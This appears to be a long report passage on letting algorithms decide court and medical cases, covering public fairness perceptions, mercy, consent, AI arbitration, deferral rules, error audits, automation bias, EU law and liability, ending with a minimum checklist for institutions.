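Public opinion matters in practice, though it can't settle what people are owed. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the justifications that advocates of new human rights have relied on, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Research in legal psychology also suggests that people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

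Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with American adults, 1,710 in September 2020 and 5,086 in March 2021. Each participant read about a man called John who lost his case. In the first experiment, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. In the second, he was always denied bail. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

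| Effect on the fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing raised ratings about as much before an algorithm as before a human. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly scored about the same as a human judge who did neither. Using an algorithm did not lower ratings clearly more when the case involved a prison sentence than when it involved a camera.

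Participants also rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John, and whether he would feel he had a voice. Differences in perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap between human and algorithm, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and voice for 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that better machines might close the gap. These percentages depend on strong assumptions that can't be tested, because the researchers measured participants' beliefs but didn't vary them. The vignettes had also said that both the judge and the algorithm were highly accurate, but participants seem to have doubted the algorithm anyway.

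The ratings come from people who read about a stranger and had to take some generous descriptions on trust. In the algorithmic hearing, for example, John spoke to a computer that could supposedly assess his credibility and emotions. Such a hearing might please observers without helping John.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments, with 7,651 participants, that added a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Overall, this closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. It closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. A court could therefore win back public approval by having a judge sign whatever the program suggests, but if people are wronged by having a machine decide their case, the signature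 doesn't change that.

People don't always prefer a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm to make the decision. They still rated human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they gained and on their own ideas of fairness.

### Mercy and exceptions

Mercy means giving someone less than the penalty the rules allow, out of compassion. A program can't feel compassion, and a person who gets a fixed penalty from one has nobody to plead with. Huq answers that, by definition, nobody has a right to mercy, so its absence wrongs no one. He adds that criminal courts have little of it left, and that it would be odd to start reviving it with algorithms.

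The first part of this answer is hasty. Nobody has a right to a pardon, but a prisoner might still have a right to ask for one and have somebody consider it. A system in which no one can show mercy differs from one in which a judge listens and refuses. Yet the same complaint applies to mandatory minimum sentences, which bind human judges. We tolerate rules without mercy when the penalty is a small fine and find them harder to defend as the penalty grows, whether a person or a machine applies them.

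Suppose a defendant missed court last year because he was in hospital. The PSA adds the same points as if he had fled. The rule is meant to identify people who won't come back, so making an exception for him would serve its purpose. He is asking for accuracy rather than compassion. A better program could record the reason for each missed date, but its designers won't foresee every reason.

Huq points out that many laws deliberately limit which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income and age, a human reviewer can't consider an applicant's other hardships either. Huq is right about strict rules, but bail isn't decided by them. A judge deciding whether a man will return to court may consider almost anything, including his sister's promise to drive him.

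Kentucky's arrangement avoids most of the problem. Its program can only release people, so no one loses a chance at mercy because of it, and the man who was in hospital can explain himself if his case goes to a judge. A system that used the same score to detain people would need someone with the time and authority to make exceptions, though the evidence on bail judges suggests that many of those exceptions would be mistakes.

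### A member of a class

A risk score describes how people with similar records behaved. A defendant might object that the court should judge him as an individual. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue more broadly in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the usual case for automation, that humans decide badly, overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people.

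Doctors and judges generalise too. A dermatologist suspects a mole is cancerous because similar moles were, and a judge distrusts a man with no fixed address because of others she has seen. Huq cites a more workable standard, under which a decision treats someone as an individual if it uses all the relevant information reasonably available. A decision based only on the PSA's nine facts falls short of this standard, and so does one that a judge has only three minutes to make. A program with more data might come closer, but the defendant would lose some privacy.

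The objection still has some force, which Huq illustrates with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend walks past and believes it is blue from looking at it. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, the owner can put his mistake down to the odds, but the friend has to wonder what went wrong with her eyes, because her belief, unlike his, responded to the actual screen.

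A clinic that sent every urgent skin patient home unseen would be right 94% of the time, but every patient with cancer could object that nobody had looked at her mole. That objection largely doesn't apply to diagnosis from a patient's own images. When the program DERM discharges a patient, it has examined a photograph of her mole, though its assessment may be wrong.

Bail decisions can't avoid relying on statistical evidence, because nobody can observe what a defendant hasn't done yet. Huq thinks such evidence is acceptable for predictions, since governments rely on it when they require seatbelts or vaccinations. But a seatbelt law imposes the same small burden on everyone, while pretrial detention takes away one person's liberty because of what others did. This is a serious objection to preventive detention, but it applies equally when a judge jails someone on her own forecast, so replacing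 the machine with a person doesn't answer it.

### Patients who would rather have a doctor

Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and they rely on a doctor to notice that they are frightened or would rather live with a small risk than have another operation. A program that only labels a mole can't notice these things, but a specialist who studies photographs doesn't either, and most women never meet the radiologist who reads their mammogram. The skin patient has this relationship with her GP, whom she can still consult.

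Trust matters more when the right choice depends on the patient's values. Her wishes may affect which of two treatments is right for her, but not whether she has a melanoma. Trust also requires honesty. A patient who learns years later that no specialist saw her mole may feel deceived, even if the diagnosis was correct. The first right that Holm (2024) proposes for patients in *AI threat to autonomy* is to know that AI was involved in their care, and how.

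The medical ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons are that physicians help patients form preferences and act on them, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients may have rational concerns about AI's long-term effects on health care and society.

*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning (2020)* supports the right to refuse but criticizes the last reason for it. It objects that if the right rested on rational interests, somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This seems correct, because a competent adult can refuse surgery for a bad reason or for none, and it is hard to see why refusing a program should require a better reason.

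Refusing a program also differs from refusing surgery, though, because the patient is asking for a specialist's time. The extra work looks modest. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 urgent skin referrals a year and DERM would discharge 30% of them. If 14% of patients refused, as they did at the two hospital sites reported in 2026, a dermatologist would review about 420 extra cases. Reviewing photographs for ten minutes per case would take 70 hours a year. A hospital can manage this unless refusals become common, and widespread refusal would itself be a sign that patients don't trust the system.

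A weaker right might satisfy some patients at a lower cost. Ploug and Holm (2022) argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* for a right to a second opinion that need not come from a physician. A second program could perhaps provide one, but only if its mistakes differed from those of the first. A 2025 commentary led by Ploug also proposes rights to an explanation and to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. Ploug argues there that patients differ in how much they care about accuracy, bias and the role of AI. If so, no single rule will suit them all, which is a good reason to let them choose.

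### Arbitration that both sides choose

Consent is easiest to get in a business dispute. Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to let a neutral person decide. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes with two parties and no oral hearing, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled. Its web page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the procedure:

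1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. They submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises these, and each party checks the summary and corrects it.
3. The AI produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
4. The AI analyses the issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the list of issues and respond to the analysis.
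5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues the final version.

A human decides every case, so this is advice rather than deferral. The arrangement still shows what meaningful consent would involve. The parties are firms arguing about money, they know what they are agreeing to, and either can refuse and keep the usual procedure.

The second step also gives each side a chance to correct misunderstandings before anybody decides, which courts seldom offer. Someone who argues before a judge usually learns only from the judgment whether the judge understood the argument, when it is too late to correct a mistake. In this respect, the parties may get a better hearing than many people get from a human alone.

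The parties have less control over what comes next. They never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators could become reviewers of a machine's output who tend to accept its conclusions even when they are wrong. The association could test this by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome in the draft. A very low figure wouldn't prove that the arbitrators were careless, since the drafts might be good, but future parties would know what they were agreeing to.

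According to the association's own early figures, simple cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Savings that large can put pressure on people to consent. Gorer fears a two-tier system, with human deliberation for valuable disputes and AI for small ones. A small builder who can't afford ordinary arbitration agrees to the AI less freely than a large firm does, although he may still be better off than if he had to abandon his claim.

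### Defendants and urgent patients

A defendant can't consent the way a construction firm can. The other party to his case is the state, which is holding him in a cell, and refusing the faster procedure means staying there longer. Defendants who plead guilty already give up a trial for a lighter sentence, and critics of plea bargaining say such choices are hardly free. In Kentucky, a defendant can decline the interview but not the risk assessment.

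How much a defendant's consent matters depends on what the program may do. If it can only release him, his consent hardly matters, because he loses nothing by being assessed and will see a judge if the program doesn't release him. If it could also detain him, people who were about to lose a job or had children at home would feel the most pressure to accept an offer of "the program now or a judge tomorrow". Because they would badly want to get out, their agreement would be little evidence that they accepted the procedure. The people whom a released defendant might harm have no chance to consent under either arrangement.

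A patient who needs urgent care may be unconscious, or in too much pain to weigh a program's error rate. Doctors treat such patients without consent, on the assumption that they would want whatever gives them the best chance. A hospital could justify using a program in the same way, but it would need the evidence that the outcome argument requires, including a reliable estimate of the program's error rate.

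Patients can't have a choice when they compete for the same thing. If a hospital runs out of ventilators, one patient can't opt out of the triage rule, because keeping his ventilator would deprive somebody else of it. The public would have to agree on the rule before anyone knew who would be ill.

A skin cancer patient falls between these cases. She is conscious and has time to decide, and clinics ask for her consent. But if the alternative to DERM is several weeks of worry, the wait limits how freely she can choose. For her consent to be meaningful, the hospital has to offer a human review within a reasonable time.

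### If the machine never erred

If a program that was always right told a patient her mole was harmless, she would have little to complain about. She might want someone to explain the result or help with a rash the program wasn't looking for, but a nurse or GP could do both. Her objections to opacity and bias, and most of her reasons for wanting a dermatologist, were worries about error. Better accuracy would also have helped Catherine Taylor and the man who missed court because he was in hospital.

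A defendant could object to being detained by a program even if it predicted with perfect accuracy that he would miss his hearing. He could say that he hasn't done anything yet, that nobody let him respond, and that a text message or a lift might have brought him to court. If the program also chose his sentence, he could object that nobody had the power to show mercy. Someone would also have had to decide how many days in jail are justified to prevent a missed hearing, which accurate predictions can't settle. No improvement in the program would remove these objections, though most of them would also apply to a judge who detained him after a three-minute hearing.

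## Oversight and responsibility when no person has seen the case

In a deferral system, most of the errors can be in cases that no person sees. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the clinician reads the 100 hard ones and makes 12 errors, while the machine makes 42 errors on the 900 it keeps. A hospital that checked only her work, even with second opinions and an annual review, would learn about 12 of the 54 errors.

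This blind spot is smaller in Kentucky, where court records show whether a defendant released without a judge came to his hearing. Oversight there mainly means checking that staff took the points from the right person's record and added them correctly. A clinic has no such record for the patients DERM discharges, so it has to look for the machine's errors itself.

### Counting errors in cases nobody opened

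A clinic can look for these errors with an audit sample, a random set of machine-decided cases that people review afterwards. Suppose reviewers check $n$ discharges and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

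By the statistical rule of three, a hospital that finds no errors in 300 reviews can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To say that it is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs 3,000 reviews with no errors. If reviewers find one error, the hospital needs about 4,700 reviews in total to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 6,300.

If DERM discharges 30% of a hospital's 10,000 urgent skin referrals a year, 3,000 reviews would cover every discharge for that year and cancel most of the saving. But the 25 NHS trusts that already use DERM could share the work. Each would review 120 discharges, taking 20 hours at ten minutes per case. Pooling the results could hide one clinic that takes bad photographs, so each site would still need the initial period of second reads that NHS England recommends.

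An audit can easily find errors in a good program. If DERM wrongly discharged one patient in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 reviews would be 22%. Hospitals should therefore publish an estimated error rate with its margin of error, and should not treat a single missed cancer as proof that the program has failed.

In *RAISE*, a proposal for safer AI in radiology, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) suggest that experts could check a percentage of a program's outputs. The size of an audit should be set as a number of reviews instead, because the upper bound on the error rate depends on that number. Checking 5% of 60,000 discharges gives 3,000 reviews, but checking 5% of 2,000 gives only 100, which is too few to rule out an error rate of 3%.

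Cardoso and colleagues also recommend automatic checks that each image is of the right kind and quality, and that the mix of the program's answers hasn't shifted. These checks cost little and cover every case. They would have detected the drift in London, where the mammography program suddenly flagged far more women than the radiologists did. They would probably not detect a rise in missed cancers. If DERM discharged 300 of every 1,000 patients and its missed cancers doubled from three to six, discharges would rise only to 303.

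The reviewer should read each audited case without knowing what the program decided, and preferably the audited cases are mixed in with deferred ones so that she can't tell them apart. She will miss some errors, and if she finds 80% of them, the hospital needs 3,750 clean reviews instead of 3,000. The hospital can match discharged patients against later cancer diagnoses to catch some of the errors that she and the program both missed, though this takes a year or more.

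A random sample will contain few people from a small group. If a group makes up 3% of discharges, the sample would need 100,000 cases to include 3,000 from it. The hospital should sample small groups more heavily and report their error rates separately.

### When the experts change

The deferral rule also relies on an estimate of the experts' accuracy, which can also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a mammography-reading workshop with 197 radiologists, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A rule that used the daily average would send radiologists too few cases at the start of the morning and too many at the end.

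The paper's method gives the deferral rule a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. One test replayed three real people's answers about small photographs of objects and animals. Compared with an ordinary deferral rule, the method raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. Each person had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the gain came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding the running record lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timetable that sends a radiologist fewer cases late in her shift. The running record matters more when someone doesn't follow the usual pattern, for instance after sleeping badly.

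Like simpler rules, the method gets the expert's results only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered. The paper suggests occasionally deferring a case to check whether she has. It also warns that managers could use the records to monitor individual workers. When the expert tires and the machine takes over more cases, more cases go unopened, so the audit should grow too.

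Overload is related to fatigue but depends on how much work reaches the expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a person whose accuracy changes with the number of cases the program has passed to her. It leaves out short-term recovery, such as after a lunch break, so its numbers shouldn't be used to set anyone's workload. A hospital can still count the cases each reader takes per session and slip in a few old ones with known answers near the end to see whether her accuracy falls.

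Staff also change. Suppose a substitute who errs on 35% of the hard scans replaces the clinician in the 1,000-scan example. If nobody changes the rule, total errors rise from 54 to 77, more than the 72 the machine would make alone. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, describe this problem and train a rule that can adapt to someone new. The rule learns from many experts how their abilities tend to vary, then adjusts to the newcomer using a small set of her decisions on cases with known answers. One version gives most weight to the past cases that resemble the current one.

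The method assumes that the newcomer resembles the experts in the training data. This is reasonable for a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital, but less so for one trained to read a different kind of scan. A small test also gives only a rough estimate of the newcomer's ability. If she gets 35 of 50 cases right, her true accuracy could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%. Such a test can help identify someone who should not receive the hard scans yet, but it is not precise enough to fine-tune a deferral rule.

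### What to tell the person who receives the case

Experts usually know when a program has passed them a case, and knowing this can change how they work. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs, and its best guess was right on half of them. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess, and 20 with both.

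Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note about deferral. Showing them the AI's guess made them less accurate. Averaged over photographs with and without the note, accuracy was 57.8% with the guess and 60.2% without it. When the guess was wrong and appeared without the note, accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the AI, so a correct guess mostly confirmed what participants already thought, while a wrong one often came when they were unsure and easily swayed. Bondi and colleagues believe the note helped because people concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult, but the team didn't test this. They also doubt that the results would hold for other data, other tasks or more expert participants.

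An experiment with clinicians supports that doubt. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians chose treatments for three cases without an AI, then for six with one. In those six, the AI either showed its predictions for all three conditions or withheld the ones likely to be wrong, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions on which the AI was likely to be wrong.

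| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. They could also see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away. In Bondi's experiment, there was only one question about each photograph, so a deferral couldn't be mistaken for a "no" in this way.

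Among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, the share of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the rest. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and Jabbour and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. The cases were online exercises, so no patients were at risk.

When a program defers whole cases, the best starting point is to tell the expert that it has deferred and to hide its guess until she has recorded her own opinion. A program that answers some questions about a patient and defers on others needs more caution, and a hospital should test how its own staff respond.

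### Checking every draft, waiting for appeals, or sampling

An institution worried about unseen errors could require a person to check everything. Los Angeles County is trying this with half a dozen civil judges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The county doesn't use the program, called Learned Hand, in its criminal courts. Learned Hand summarises hundreds of pages of legal argument and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of the judge's writing. The judge must review and edit each draft before adopting it. The pilot costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027.

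This is advice rather than deferral, since a judge decides every case. But if a judge signs a draft without reading the file, the program has in effect decided the case. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, warned that a draft influences a judge who hasn't yet formed her own view, and said that drafts by human clerks do too. A judge outside the pilot made the same point anonymously. The program's maker says it checks every sentence against the cited sources. That should catch invented precedents, but it doesn't show whether the judge would have reached a different conclusion by starting from the file.

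Reviewers can also miss plain mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports on US federal judges who withdrew opinions containing AI-generated errors. One judge explained that the document was a draft and should never have entered the court's records. The office that administers the federal courts doesn't keep systematic figures on such incidents, so nobody knows how often drafts get through unread. In interim guidance, the office cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI.

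At the other extreme, the machine could make the first decision, and an expert would review a case only when somebody appeals. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose this in *How AI can learn from the law*, using higher courts as the model and giving medical examples such as the allocation of organs. They argue that this saves most of the experts' time and lets them add moral reasoning and facts about the patient that the program couldn't use.

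An invented example shows how these designs compare with a random audit. A program makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who starts from the program's draft notices 40% of the errors, and one who starts without it notices 80%. Ten of the 50 people who received wrong decisions appeal, as do 40 people whose decisions were right.

| Design | Cases people read | Errors corrected | Errors left |
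|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every draft | 1,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Appeal | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Random audit | 100 | 4 | 46 |

Reviewing every draft corrects the most errors but takes 20 times as much reading as appeals do. It is also the most vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. If the reviewer noticed only 10% of the errors, she would read 1,000 cases to correct five. The court could measure how many errors judges notice by giving them drafts of old cases with deliberate mistakes.

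Appeals are the most efficient form of oversight, provided that the reviewer reads the file before seeing the program's answer. But they work only when people know that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to object. The institution also learns little from appeals about the errors that no one reports. If eight appeals succeed, the program could have made eight errors or several hundred.

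An appeal is also useless against the errors that matter most in the systems this report has followed. In both systems, the machine acts alone only when it gives people the answer they hoped for. A patient whom DERM wrongly discharges or a defendant whom Kentucky wrongly releases sees no reason to appeal, and a person whom the defendant later robs had no chance to contest the release. Appeals would do much more good if a program refused people housing or kept them in jail.

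The audit corrects the fewest errors, but it doesn't depend on anybody complaining, and it is the only one of the three that estimates how many errors remain. If it finds four errors in 100 cases, the estimated error rate is about 4%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The institution can then adjust the cut-off or suspend the program, which helps everyone who comes later. The audit does nothing for people outside the sample who were wronged, so any system that can refuse people something also needs an appeal.

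### Rules that require a human

Many governments have relied on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend it, 23 of them laws or bills. By human oversight he means a person's judgment on a particular decision, as when a judge chooses whether to follow a risk score. He found that most research suggests people can't do this reliably. He also argues that an oversight policy that doesn't work gives governments false confidence in bad algorithms, and lets agencies and software vendors shift blame to the employee who was supposed to catch the errors.

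Green proposes requiring an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

His criticism is strong against the Los Angeles design, and the experiments by Bondi and Jabbour support it. It has less force against an audit by someone who doesn't know the machine's answer and so can't defer to it. There are also exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who were less likely to follow faulty scores. Approval in advance isn't enough by itself. The London mammography program would probably have passed a review based on its old scans, but its problems appeared only when it was used with newer scanners.

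*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, somebody can correct a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people look at combined results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the program. In compliance oversight, an official enforces legal and contractual duties. When a program discharges a patient by itself, nobody can correct that output in time, so her safety depends on what the hospital learned from earlier patients. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and an auditor who can only write reports is in that position.

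### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A clinic in the EU that discharged patients on a program's label alone would probably have to meet these conditions.

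In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign the result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The judgment concerned lending, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a hospital to avoid the rule by relying on a doctor who nearly always accepts the program's label.

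The GDPR doesn't cover Kentucky, and England has its own version, which Parliament loosened in 2025. Criminal courts in the EU come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to look at every case, so a program that discharges patients autonomously could comply if people monitored it properly and had the power to stop it.

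These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

| High-risk use | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
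| Stand-alone systems, including those for the administration of justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The old dates come from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, which lists human oversight among the postponed duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the 2027 date covers the administration of justice and the 2028 date covers AI in medical devices. For courts, the Act covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A tool like Learned Hand would fit that description, but a case lottery like Poland's probably wouldn't. Until the new dates, the GDPR and existing rules on medical devices still apply.

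### Who answers for the error

Suppose DERM labels a melanoma benign, nobody reviews the label, and the patient comes back eight months later with advanced cancer. She could blame the company that made DERM, the hospital that used it, the official who accepted its threshold, or the staff who dealt with her.

The easiest person to blame is whoever was closest to the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame. A doctor who has five minutes to check each of DERM's proposed discharges is in this position. So is a Kentucky pretrial officer who follows the rule and releases a man, especially since the officer could have asked permission to take the case to a judge. When no clinician has seen the label,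 the blame could fall on the GP who referred the patient or the assistant who took the photograph.

Clinicians should answer for what they did and saw, not for a label that nobody showed them. The assistant is responsible for photographing the right mole, and the dermatologist for her reading of the cases that reach her.

The developer should be held responsible if the program performed worse than the developer had claimed, or if the developer knew of a fault and did not disclose it. The hospital should share responsibility because it decided whether to use the program without clinical review, which patients were eligible and how often to check the results.

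The hospital should answer to the patient first, because it decided that nobody would look at her case, it gains from the time saved, and it holds the records that show what happened. If the program was faulty, the hospital can then seek to recover the compensation from the developer. Making the hospital answer first also spares the patient from working out whether the fault lay in the photograph, the software or the cut-off before she knows whom to approach.

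Responsibility is hardest to assign when the error was expected. If a program misses 5% of cancers, as the hospital knew it would when it approved the threshold, some patients will be harmed although nobody broke a rule. An ordinary negligence claim may fail because the patient would have to show that somebody acted unreasonably. The hospital should still compensate her, because it accepted a known rate of such errors in exchange for shorter queues, and it would be unfair to leave her to bear the harm from a policy that benefits other patients. This is a moral judgment, and a court might not order compensation.

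The official who set the threshold should answer to the institution and the public for choosing it, and for ignoring any audit that shows it is wrong. She should not have to pay damages personally, because she would then protect herself by deferring nearly every case. In Kentucky, the state supreme court made the rule, so the court should answer for the number of wrongful releases expected under it, rather than the officer who applied it correctly.

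Courts differ from hospitals because the law protects judges from lawsuits. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided in August 2026, a man sued a Nevada state judge who had denied five of his motions in a divorce case. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, the judge had rejected the motions for lacking a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had decided the motions and nobody had read them, though a careless person could have made the same mistake.

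The federal court dismissed the lawsuit because judicial immunity protects judges from such claims even when they act in error or maliciously. It reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and that Phillips had cited no authority showing that the judge had clearly acted without jurisdiction. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that the judge used AI at all.

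The court therefore decided only that an allegation of complete reliance on AI did not remove the judge's immunity from this lawsuit. It didn't find that she had used AI, or that judges may delegate their decisions to it. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point that litigants can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. But they can hardly complain about AI use they don't know about, and no rule in Los Angeles requires judges to disclose that they used Learned Hand. If litigants can't sue the judge, the court should at least have to tell them how it produced the ruling.

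### A minimum list

A hospital or court that lets a program decide cases alone should have at least five things in place before it starts.

1. A named owner of the threshold. One person signs for the cut-off and for the number of errors the institution expects it to cause, and has the authority to change it or suspend the program.
2. A published rule. Anyone can read who is eligible, what the cut-off is and when a person takes over. Poland's justice ministry published its account of SLPS only after a court ruling, and an institution shouldn't wait for one. Staff also tell each person whose case the machine decides alone that no specialist or judge has seen it.
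3. An audit. Reviewers who don't know the program's answer check a random sample, large enough to rule out the error rate that the institution considers unacceptable. The institution publishes the results, including those for small groups, and checks its experts' accuracy as well.
4. An appeal. Someone with the power to change the decision reads the file before seeing what the program decided. For a discharged patient, who has no reason to appeal, the equivalent is a quick way back to a dermatologist if her mole changes.
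5. A stopping rule, written in advance. If a hospital will accept one missed cancer per 1,000 discharges, it could suspend autonomous discharge when reviewers find a seventh in an audit of 3,000. A program exactly at the limit would trigger this rule about 3% of the time, and one with three times the permitted error rate about 79% of the time. The hospital also needs a plan for the cases that would then return to its specialists, because otherwise the owner of the threshold will be reluctant to stop the program.
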